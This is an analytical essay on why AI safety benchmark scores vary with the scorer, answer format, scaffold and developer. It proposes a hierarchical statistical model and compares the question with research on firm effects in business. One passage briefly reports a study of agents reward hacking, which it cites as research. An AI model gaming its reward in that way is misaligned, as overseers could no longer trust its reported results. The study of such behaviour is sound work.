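The clinical study's error rates also depend on who marked the options. The first radiologist marked 33 per cent of them as high-risk, and a second, following the same written rules, marked 69 per cent. All the published rates use the first radiologist's marks.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the scoring matters for five benchmarks of harmful requests in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each has its own prompts and its own scorer, which is a judge model with instructions and a threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They tested 13 open-weight models with every combination of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, so all the scorers graded the same answers.

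The scorers disagreed widely about the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | Answers rated unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97 |
| StrongREJECT | 45 |
| HarmEval | 35 |
| HEx-PHI | 29 |
| JailbreakBench | 12 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer does so only if the answer contains specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons meant to distinguish between models.

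Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across sets of prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result only suggestive because their sample was small.

The choice of scorer also changed the order of the models, although the top and bottom were fairly stable. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. A benchmark may therefore reliably identify an unusually safe or unsafe developer, while the order of the others depends on the scorer. The study can't directly measure how much of the variation in safety is explained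 by the developer, because nine of its 13 models are modified versions.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks' orderings of the models was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a company that leads on privacy in one benchmark may not lead in another. Within the same benchmark, however, models' privacy ranks had an average correlation of 0.69 with their ranks on other harms. If each hazard has its own test, as with cheating and prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker, a company's apparent strength on one hazard may partly reflect how that test is scored.

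### A change of format can reverse the order

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested one model from each of six developers on four safety benchmarks. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and manage its calls. Across 60,112 scored answers, the benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variance, the model 1.5 per cent and the scaffold 0.5 per cent. Because the study included only one model per developer, nobody can separate the developer's share from the model's.

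These percentages are small because they are shares of the variance among individual answers. Much of the benchmark's share reflects difficulty, since models called directly passed 83.5 per cent of the items on a truthfulness test but only 33.8 per cent on a sycophancy test. The interaction between model and benchmark matters more for comparing companies, and it explained 1.9 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the models' overall differences did.

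Gringras also estimated how well the models' average scores would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58. The data therefore don't show whether a single average score for these models is almost useless or quite reliable.

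In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same 70 sycophancy questions in two formats. In one, the model picked from a list of options and a program recorded its choice. In the other, the model answered in its own words and a judge model graded the answer.

| Model | Non-sycophantic, multiple choice (%) | Non-sycophantic, own words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
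| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

OpenAI's model led Anthropic's by 15 points on the multiple-choice version of the test and trailed it by 15 points when the models answered in their own words. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring, because both changed together. A buyer comparing the two companies would reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they saw.

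The same scaffold can also raise one company's score and lower another's. In a map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. On the sycophancy test, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. It usually hid the multiple-choice options from the model calls that answered the parts. On two other tests, restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the points that four models had lost under the scaffold, but none of the points Llama 4 had lost.

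### How testing rules can create a developer effect

Scoring rules distort a comparison of companies when they favour or penalise the way one company's model lays out its answers. Meta's Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before settling on one, so Gringras's program scores the last answer in each response. That rule raised Llama 4's accuracy on a test of social bias from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent and made no material difference to the other models.

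Judge models can respond to style too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, cited by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, found that an apology at the start of an answer could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 per cent. If a company trains all its models to apologise when they refuse, a judge's bias could raise or lower all their scores. In *SHARP*, the three judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and their makers' models had the three lowest average risks among the four developers with two models each. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and the ranking may be right, but Abhishek and colleagues present their scores as valid only for that set of judges.

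A missing test can also favour one company. In Gringras's averages for models called directly, Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes first with 89.6 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 second with 85.2. Gemini's average leaves out the sycophancy test, on which no model scored above 49 per cent. Opus's average includes it, so Opus must have averaged about 94 per cent or more on the other three tests, which puts it ahead of Gemini on the tests that both models took.

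Testing rules create a developer effect most directly when they include external safeguards for some companies and not others. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations and gives models credit for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This gives only proprietary models credit for their developers' filters, although the rule makes sense for the company's aim of simulating what a motivated misuser would face with each model.

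Suppose two developers train equally safe models, but only the one with closed models runs a filter. The filter blocks half of the harmful requests its models would have answered.

| Developer | Harmful requests refused by its models alone (%) | Harmful requests refused or blocked in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 70, 80, 90 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Closed | 70, 80, 90 | 85, 90, 95 |

The developer explains none of the variance between the models alone (η² = 0). In the test, the developers' averages are 80 and 90, and the developer explains 150 ÷ 400, or 38 per cent, of the variance (the ordinary ε² is 0.22). Real safeguards can make a bigger difference than this, judging by the gap Failure-First found between the same models on OpenRouter and on Ollama.

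Whether safeguards should count depends on the question. A customer who uses the developer's service benefits from its filter, and running one is part of the developer's safety practice. But the filter isn't evidence that the developer trains safer models. To test that, researchers would have to turn safeguards off for every model or use the same ones for all of them. Outsiders can add a filter to an open-weight model, but they usually can't turn off a closed model's filter.

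The rule can also reduce the share of variation in safety scores that the developer appears to explain. OpenAI and Google release both open-weight and closed models, so Artificial Analysis's approach would test some of their models with safeguards and others without, which adds variation within each company.

### The tested system may not be the one in use

Even a careful researcher can test the wrong model by mistake. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. After this and some smaller exclusions, the estimate of how well average scores carry over rose from zero to 0.25.

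Users have a similar problem when they try to apply a published result to the service they pay for. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. To connect a published safety test to a live service, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the developer tested, which version the service runs, and which changes in behaviour would lead the provider to repeat the test or narrow its safety claims. None of the 13 companies published all of this.

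The audit also found that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. In other checks, behaviour varied between languages within a single service and over 30 days of repeated testing. Without better documentation, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these differences come from the model, a hidden prompt, a filter, the routing of requests or an update. A comparison of developers that uses hosted models may therefore credit or blame DeepSeek for something a hosting company did. A later researcher who requests a model by the same name may also be testing a different system.

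## A hierarchical model that separates the explanations

An AI model's safety score can depend on who built it, how capable it is, when it came out and how it was tested. Most studies allow for only one or two of these factors at a time. A hierarchical model has separate terms for nested levels (here test items, AI models and developers) and estimates them together. Its data would be individual answers, each graded safe or unsafe, from many AI models on several shared benchmarks.

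### The terms

The hierarchical model predicts the log-odds of a safe answer. If an AI model answers safely with probability p, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Probabilities of 50, 73 and 88 per cent correspond to log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added without producing a probability above 100 per cent.

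log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × capability + β₂ × release date + β₃ × open weights + D + M + B + I + DB + MB

The last column shows invented values for one model answering one item:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ (intercept) | Log-odds for an average closed model on an average item | +1.0 |
| β₁ × capability | Effect of one standard deviation of capability, times the model's distance from average | 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 |
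| β₂ × release date | Effect of one year, times the model's distance from the average date | 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2 |
| β₃ × open weights | Difference for open-weight models (1 if open, 0 if closed) | −0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| D (developer) | Shift common to all of a developer's models | +0.6 |
| M (model within developer) | The model's own distance from its developer's level | −0.2 |
| B (benchmark) | How easy the benchmark is to pass, including its scoring | −0.7 |
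| I (item) | How easy the item is compared with the rest of its benchmark | −1.1 |
| DB (developer by benchmark) | The developer's particular strength or weakness on this benchmark | +0.3 |
| MB (model by benchmark) | The model's own strength or weakness on this benchmark | −0.1 |
| Total | | +0.3 |

Log-odds of 0.3 mean a 57 per cent chance of a safe answer. Without the two developer terms, the log-odds would be −0.6 and the chance 35 per cent.

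The intercept and the three slopes are single numbers. The six lettered terms are random effects, meaning the analyst treats each set of shifts as a sample from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates that distribution's variance. One variance then describes how widely developers differ, whereas Failure-First's analysis had to fit 12 separate averages.

Real data may need more terms, and one for groups of similar prompts would be sensible. Similar prompts tend to get similar answers, so a hundred of them may contain much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that treating prompts as independent could overstate their effective number by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, though they tested only two small models.

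Grading each answer only as safe or unsafe also hides incompetence, because a failed attempt at harm gets the same grade as a refusal. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) had a similar problem with capability scores, because some runs finished without a genuine attempt at the task. It analysed whether a run was a genuine attempt separately from how well the genuine attempts scored. Safety researchers could likewise separate refusals from failed attempts at harm.

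### The developer's share

The developer's share of the differences between models' overall safety is

σ²(D) ÷ [σ²(D) + σ²(M)]

where σ² is the variance of a set of shifts. This is an ICC that allows for capability, release date and openness.

If the developer and model variances are both 0.4, the developer's share is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50 per cent. On a single benchmark, the share also depends on the interaction variances. If these are 0.1 for developers and 0.3 for models, the developer's share is (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 42 per cent.

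For individual answers, the denominator also includes the variance between benchmarks (say 1), the variance between items (say 2) and the random variance of a single answer, which is π² ÷ 3 = 3.29 on the log-odds scale. The developer's share falls to 0.5 ÷ 7.49, or 7 per cent. All three figures come from the same fitted model, so a study can report each one with its denominator.

### Precedents from capability testing

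Researchers have already fitted similar models to capability scores. The UK AI Security Institute has a software package for this called HiBayES. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used it to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude correctly answered about 47 per cent of the coding questions and 84 per cent of the reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78 per cent, because most of the questions tested reasoning, but the HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues mention developers as another possible source of variation, but their worked examples have no developer term.

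A much larger study, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026), fitted ten random effects to 29,923 observations, each recording whether an agent solved a task. The data covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The fit took about five and a half hours on an Apple M1 Max chip, so this kind of analysis needs little computing power.

The standard deviation of the lasting differences between models was 0.78, which is a variance of 0.61. All the published variances and the randomness of single answers add up to about 19.3. Lasting differences between models therefore account for about 3 per cent of the variation in individual results, while benchmarks and tasks account for 61 per cent. A developer term would split the 0.61 into variance shared by models from the same company and variance specific to each model.

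The study also suggests that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. If safety tests behave similarly, a study of developers should add more benchmarks before adding more similar tasks.

### Partial pooling

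Some developers have many models in a sample and others only one. If a developer's only model is unusually safe, we can't tell from its score whether the cause is the developer or something specific to that model. Partial pooling therefore pulls each developer's estimate towards the value expected from its models' capability, date and openness, and pulls more strongly when the developer has fewer models.

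The average shift of n models from one developer has a variance of σ²(D) + σ²(M) ÷ n, because the models' own shifts partly cancel. The share of this variance that comes from the developer is the share of the observed deviation that the estimate keeps:

share kept = σ²(D) ÷ [σ²(D) + σ²(M) ÷ n]

If the two variances are equal, this simplifies to n ÷ (n + 1). A developer with one model keeps half of its observed deviation, and a developer with six models keeps six-sevenths. (This assumes that the tests are long enough to measure each model precisely. With short tests, the estimates should move further towards the expected value.)

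Pooling can change how companies rank. Suppose developer A's only model is 0.9 above expectation in log-odds, while developer B's six models average 0.6 above. The pooled estimates are 0.45 for A and 0.51 for B. B now ranks higher because six models give stronger evidence than one that a developer's models are generally safe.

Pooling also keeps models with perfect scores in the analysis. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for models that use tools, analysed its results with a separate, unpooled term for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so their best-fitting terms were infinite. The analysis had to exclude them, which left 174,928 observations from 27 models. A comparison of developers that did the same would lose some of the strongest results for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Partial pooling would give each excluded model a high but finite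 estimate.

### What few developers cost

Even with good data on every model, estimates of the developer's share are very uncertain when there are few developers. Suppose a study has ten developers with four models each and estimates an ICC of 0.50. This example ignores measurement error and the adjustments for capability, date and openness.

The expected mean square is σ²(M) + 4σ²(D) between developers and σ²(M) within them. If F is the ratio of the two observed mean squares, the standard estimate is

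ICC = (F − 1) ÷ (F + 3)

An estimate of 0.50 therefore means that F = 5. Let θ be the true ratio σ²(D) ÷ σ²(M), so that the expected mean squares have a ratio of 1 + 4θ. If the shifts are normally distributed, F ÷ (1 + 4θ) follows an F distribution with 9 and 30 degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of that distribution lies between 0.281 and 2.575. The 95 per cent interval follows in three steps:

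- 1 + 4θ lies between 5 ÷ 2.575 = 1.94 and 5 ÷ 0.281 = 17.8.
- θ lies between 0.24 and 4.2.
- The ICC, which equals θ ÷ (1 + θ), lies between 0.19 and 0.81.

So a study of 40 models could not tell whether the developer accounts for a fifth of the differences between models or four-fifths. More models from the same companies would help much less than more companies:

| Developers | Models per developer | Total models | 95% interval for an estimated ICC of 0.50 |
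|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.30 to 0.78 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

Bosnjakovic's study measured 18 behaviours in about three models from each of six developers. Its results implied an ICC of roughly 0.40 for most of the behaviours, and the same method gives an interval from zero to 0.86 for that estimate.

These intervals treat the developers as a sample from a wider population. A buyer choosing among ten existing companies needs only the differences between those ten, which are easier to estimate.

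A Bayesian analysis may give a narrower interval, but part of the gain can come from its prior, the assumption about how plausible each value is before the data come in. Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between domains a prior with 95 per cent of its weight below 0.2. Coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 in log-odds, and thousands of answers were enough to override the prior in the estimates for each domain. Ten developers would often be too few to override a prior that tight, so the estimate of the developer's share would be too low. Hardy and colleagues used a much looser prior, with half its weight above 1.9. With so few developers, researchers should report the share under several priors.

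### Variance that belongs to more than one explanation

If the safest companies also build the most capable models, developer and capability explain some of the same variation. Suppose capability alone explains 40 per cent of the variation in safety, developer alone explains 50 per cent, and the two together explain 60. Of those 60 points, only developer can explain 20, only capability can explain 10, and either could explain the other 30.

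No statistical method can divide those 30 points uniquely. Averaging over both orders, as Mertens and colleagues did in their study of capability, attributes 35 per cent to the developer and 25 per cent to capability. That convention is reasonable, but the developer's range of 20 to 50 per cent is more informative.

A basic hierarchical model divides the overlap between capability and developer by assuming that developers' shifts in safety are unrelated to their models' capability. If they are related, the capability slope can absorb part of the developer effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by splitting capability into the developer's average and each model's distance from that average. The slope for that distance then depends only on comparisons within companies. The split does not remove the overlap between developers' average capability and their safety.

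The capability slopes may also differ between companies. In Wang and colleagues' data, more capable models were safer at some companies and less safe at others. The hierarchical model can give each company its own slope, but how much the slopes vary is hard to estimate with only a few models per company.

Openness is even harder to separate from the developer, because only companies that release both open-weight and closed models provide evidence of how openness relates to safety within a company.

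### Capability may be part of the developer's effect

Adjusting for capability can also remove part of the developer's effect on safety. Suppose a company improves its training data, which raises the log-odds of a safe answer by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 by making its models more capable. The total effect is 1.0, but an analysis that adjusts for capability would credit the company with only 0.5.

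A company may also choose a model's release date and openness for safety reasons. It may delay a launch to finish safety testing, or keep the weights closed so that it can run external safeguards. Adjusting for release date and openness removes the benefit of these decisions from the developer effect.

Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. A buyer who wants to know which company's models are safer needs the unadjusted difference. The adjusted difference shows whether a company's models are safer than others of similar capability. Publishing both would show how much of the difference is associated with capability.

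### Models with more than one developer

The hierarchical model assumes that different developers' shifts are independent, but companies often build on each other's work. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into two small models that started from Alibaba's Qwen, and other teams then trained new models from those two. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined 12 of these new models and found traces of the distillation in all of them. One of the 12, ZR1-1.5B, combines training by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zyphra.

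Such links can make developers look more alike than they would if they had worked separately. They also reduce the independent evidence, so if four of ten developers build on Qwen, the interval for the ICC should be wider than it would be for ten independent developers.

Near-copies within one company have the opposite effect and inflate the developer's share. Hardy and colleagues counted GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models. That made sense for ranking agents, but in a study of developers it would make OpenAI's models look more alike, because both settings use the same weights.

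Adding a random effect for the base model would help where a model's ancestry is known. Another option is to resample whole families of related models when calculating uncertainty. *Spanner* (2026), which measures how closely models are related, did this with 54 documented lineages. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's origin, outsiders can sometimes test for it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed that a leaked Mistral model, Miqu-70B, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

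### Predicting the next release

A high ICC doesn't show that differences between developers last. A direct test is to predict how safe each developer's next model will be:

1. Fit the hierarchical model to every release before a chosen date.
2. Predict each developer's next model from its capability, release date and openness alone.
3. Predict it again with the developer's pooled shift included.
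4. Run the same safety tests on the new models and compare the errors of the two sets of predictions.
5. Repeat with later dates.

If the developer's record doesn't reduce the errors, it doesn't help anyone choose a new model, even if the ICC was large among the old ones.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) provides data for a small version of this test. Two generations of models from four developers answered the same 726 adversarial prompts, and people rated how harmful the answers were. The table compares three predictions of each later model's attack success rate: the developer's earlier rate, the average of all four earlier rates, and the midpoint of those two, which is what partial pooling would give with one model per developer and equal variances.

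| Developer | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) | Prediction: same rate | Prediction: overall average | Prediction: halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 | 27.5 | 15.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.5 | 26.8 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 27.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral | 67.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Typical error (points) | | | 15 | 15 | 7 |

(The rates average text-only and multimodal prompts. Anthropic's earlier rate was below 3 per cent, and the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

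The developers stayed in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But predicting that each developer would repeat its earlier rate worked no better than ignoring the developer. The halfway prediction cut the typical error by about half, so these companies' records were useful only after allowing for the chance that an extreme result would not repeat.

Four developers are far too few to settle the question. The test also doesn't adjust for capability or size, and Mistral's later model was much larger than its earlier one. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, so part of the change in rates could come from the raters. The table uses Ford and colleagues' rates for individual models, which don't match the percentage changes in their summary.

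### Has anyone fitted the full model to safety data?

No published study appears to have used a hierarchical model to separate these explanations. Such models are uncommon in AI evaluation. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a related method as established in other fields but not commonly used by AI evaluators. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), which uses HiBayES, calls hierarchical models "largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

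Gringras's analysis came close to such a model, with terms for AI model, benchmark and scaffold and for the interactions between them, but it included only one AI model per developer. Gringras planned to include a random effect for test cases but used a simpler regression. Gringras projected that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, rather than four of each, would raise the reliability of the AI models' average scores only from 0.25 to 0.51.

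Other studies have fitted parts of the model. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) used random effects in an analysis of reward hacking and found that the problem an agent was working on accounted for 31 per cent of the variation under the baseline condition, but the analysis had no developer term. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research prompts, included the developer only as Anthropic or not Anthropic, so it gives the difference between Anthropic and the other developers but not the variance among developers.

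*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of capability, comes closest to estimating a developer term. It analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, with a random effect for each model's contributor and slopes for model size that could differ between groups. The contributor accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance that affects rankings, more than the model's architecture. But the contributor category combined the source of a submission with other information, such as whether its documentation was missing, so it isn't the same as the developer.

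Gray Swan's tracker would be a good starting point, since its detailed results are public. Researchers would need to add capability scores measured under uniform conditions and record which models share a base. Some models lack results for certain tests, and partial pooling can handle these gaps only if enough models have results on several of the same tests to link the benchmarks.

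## Persistent differences between firms in other industries

Researchers in business strategy have been measuring company effects since the 1980s, usually on profits and with data on hundreds or thousands of companies. *How much does industry matter?* (Rumelt, 1991) produced the best-known result. It divided up the variation in return on assets, a business's yearly operating income as a percentage of the assets it uses. It used accounts that the US Federal Trade Commission had collected from 1974 to 1977 for the separate lines of business inside manufacturing companies.

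The analysis treats each return as a sum of effects, much as the hierarchical model does with safety. Procter & Gamble's nappy business might do well because baby care is a profitable industry, because Procter & Gamble runs all its businesses well, or because of something particular to that one business. The year may also have been a good one. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, repeated the exercise on the accounts of American public companies from 1981 to 1994, in services and trade as well as manufacturing. Misangyi, Elms and colleagues (2006), in *A New Perspective on a Fundamental Debate*, list both sets of shares:

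| Source of variation | Rumelt (%) | McGahan and Porter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Business unit | 44.2 | 31.7 |
| Corporate parent | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Industry | 4.0 | 18.7 |
| Industry in a particular year | 5.3 | Not included |
| Year | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Overlap of parent and industry | 0.0 | −5.5 |
| Unexplained | 44.8 | 48.4 |

Rumelt's figures are for the larger of two samples, which covers 2,810 businesses at 463 companies. The unexplained part is mostly year-to-year change within the same business. The overlap is negative in the later study because parent companies seemed to help most in the less profitable industries.

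Rumelt concluded that corporate parentage was "quite unimportant". If the same were true of AI, knowing which company built a model would do little to help predict its measured safety.

### Why the parent's share came out small

The parent effect covers only what a company's businesses have in common on average. *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?* (Bowman and Helfat, 2001) gives the example of Disney, which uses its cartoon characters in both films and theme parks. If the characters helped the parks a great deal and the films only slightly, the parent effect would include only the average of the two benefits. The parks' extra benefit would count as a business effect, although it comes from the same corporate decision. The business-unit share is large partly because it includes all lasting differences that the industry and the parent's average don't explain, even those due to luck in a business's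 early history.

Many of the companies also had only one business. Most studies set the parent effect of such companies to zero, so all of their lasting advantages count as business effects. McGahan and Porter's companies averaged 1.76 businesses each. In a later study, they left out the single-business companies, and the parent's share rose from 13.7 to 23.7 per cent while the business share fell by a similar amount.

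The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Using the same data that gave 1.6 per cent for the parent, Rumelt got 11 to 12 per cent from an analysis of variance, which adds one factor at a time and records how much more each explains. Rumelt distrusted the higher figure because the parent was added before the business units, so its share could include some of their variation. Bowman and Helfat treat it as an upper bound. The lower figure is also uncertain, since simulations by Brush and Bromiley showed that its method can give very different answers for samples with the same true effects. A later analysis that avoided the usual statistical assumptions, *Industry, corporate, and segment effects and business performance*, found corporate factors more than ten times better than industry at predicting a business's profit position.

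Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, explains why shares based on sums of squares are hard to compare. In a simulation where industries and businesses mattered equally, industry explained 51 per cent of the variation and business 19 per cent with two businesses per industry. With 167 businesses per industry, the figures were 33 and 38 per cent. When an industry has only two businesses, their average still contains half the variance of their individual differences, and the method counts that half as an industry effect. The usual adjustment for the number of groups didn't solve the problem, because it allowed for random variation from year to year but not for differences between businesses.

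Someone analysing individual answers from AI models could easily make the same mistake, because correcting only for the randomness of answers would still attribute some of the differences between models to the developer.

Vanneste therefore combined only studies that estimated the variances themselves, which gave 18 samples with about 225,000 yearly observations. On average, industry accounted for 8 per cent of the variance in performance, the parent company for 14 per cent and the individual business for 36 per cent.

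### How far a developer resembles a parent

An AI developer is roughly like a corporate parent, and a model line, such as Google's Flash models, is like one of its business units. To compare the shares, it helps to leave out industry and yearly variation and ask how much of the lasting difference between businesses belongs to the parent. The formula is the same as for the developer's ICC:

| Study | Parent (%) | Business (%) | Parent's share of the two (%) |
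|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelt | 1.6 | 44.2 | 3 |
| McGahan and Porter | 4.3 | 31.7 | 12 |
| Misangyi and colleagues | 7.2 | 36.6 | 16 |
| Vanneste, average of 18 samples | 14 | 36 | 28 |

Even the highest of these is below the 34 and 57 per cent that Wang and colleagues found for AI developers after adjusting for capability. This gap is plausible because a conglomerate's jet-engine and insurance businesses may share little beyond a head office, while one developer's models often share training data, code and the people who decide what the models should refuse. A small parent effect among conglomerates is therefore weak evidence against a developer effect in AI.

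The parallel is also imperfect because these studies measure the same business year after year, so researchers can separate its lasting level of performance from its good and bad years. In the hierarchical analysis by Misangyi and colleagues, 48 per cent of all the variation was temporary. A released AI model's weights don't change, and a developer's good and bad years show up as differences between its successive models, which count against the developer's share. If temporary variation counted against the parent's share in Vanneste's average in the same way, that share would fall from 28 to about 15 per cent.

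Some of that temporary variation may still come from the company. Bowman and Helfat review four older studies that associated 6 to 44 per cent of the variance in company profits with who was chief executive. These estimates also include anything else that changed during a chief executive's term. An average over many years would hide effects like these, and so would a statistical model that gives each developer a single fixed effect even if its leaders or methods change.

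These shares do not show what companies should do differently. As Vanneste points out, if a parent company is good at choosing profitable industries, that skill is counted as an industry effect.

### Productivity and management

Profits depend on prices and market power as well as on how well a company works. Economists who study productivity instead measure how much a factory produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

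Productivity gaps between plants also last. When researchers predict a plant's productivity from its level a year earlier, the coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a plant that is 10 per cent above average one year would typically be 6 to 8 per cent above average the next.

But this kind of productivity is a residual, which Syverson calls "a measure of our ignorance". If one plant has better-trained workers and the data record only their hours, the plant will look more efficient. The residual safety scores of AI developers have the same weakness.

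Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, tried to observe one possible cause directly. Their interviewers asked managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracked production, set targets and dealt with poor performance. They scored each practice from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know the companies' financial results. To check the scores, different interviewers spoke to different managers at 64 of the firms, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73.

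Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Good management may have caused their success, but success may also make it easier for firms to pay for good managers and new systems. The survey alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Practices also vary within companies. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 35,000 American plants and found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. A company's name is therefore an imperfect guide to its practices, whether or not those practices work. An AI developer might likewise test its flagship model for months and a cheap model for days.

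### The experiment in Indian weaving plants

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) answered the question of cause for one group of firms in *Does Management Matter?* They recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which had 28 plants in total. They randomly assigned 11 firms, with 14 plants in the experiment, to receive free help from an international consulting company. The other six firms, with one plant each, served as controls. The remaining eight plants were not part of the experiment.

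Consultants spent a month examining every plant in the experiment, including the controls, to give the researchers comparable data. They then spent four more months at each treatment plant, helping it adopt 38 practices. These were mostly basic routines, such as recording defects and their causes, maintaining machines before they broke down and tracking yarn stocks. The treatment plants raised the share of the practices they used by about 38 percentage points, and the control plants by 12.

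Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, relative to the controls. That is a large gain from a few months of advice, but on a logarithmic scale it is only about a tenth of the five-to-one gap between firms that Syverson cites for India and China. The comparison is rough, since the five-to-one figure is an average over many industries.

According to the researchers, most of the firms lacked these practices because their owners either hadn't heard of them or doubted that they would help, not because the practices were unprofitable. Competition also hadn't forced the badly managed firms to close.

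Some of the same researchers returned to the plants in 2017, nine years after the experiment began. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more of them than the control plants did. Managers most often blamed the losses on staff turnover and directors' lack of time. Many practices had spread from the treatment plants to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

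### Why a variance share could not have shown this

Before the experiment, a researcher could have calculated how much of the variation in the plants' productivity was associated with which firm owned them. A large share might have reflected management, but it might just as well have reflected newer looms, richer owners or a better location. Random assignment accounts for these other differences, including unmeasured ones, because on average they are equally common in both groups. With only 17 firms, the groups could still have differed by chance, so the researchers used permutation tests, which compare the result with those that other random assignments would have produced.

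A variance share can also miss a practice that works. Suppose ten invented factories each have 20 accidents a year, and a new type of machine guard would halve that number:

| Factories with the guard | Accidents at each factory | Share of variance explained by the guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | None, because nothing varies |
| Five of ten | 10 or 20 | 100% |
| All ten | 10 | None, because nothing varies |

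If a machine guard prevents ten accidents a year at every factory that has one, how much of the variance in accidents between factories it explains still depends on how many have it. When every factory has one, the guard explains none of that variance. A small developer effect in AI would therefore not show that safety practices are useless, since every developer might be using the same effective ones.

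The Indian study tested 38 practices as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Its results apply most directly to firms like those 17, which started from a low level and agreed to take part.

### Hospital death rates and the luck of small numbers

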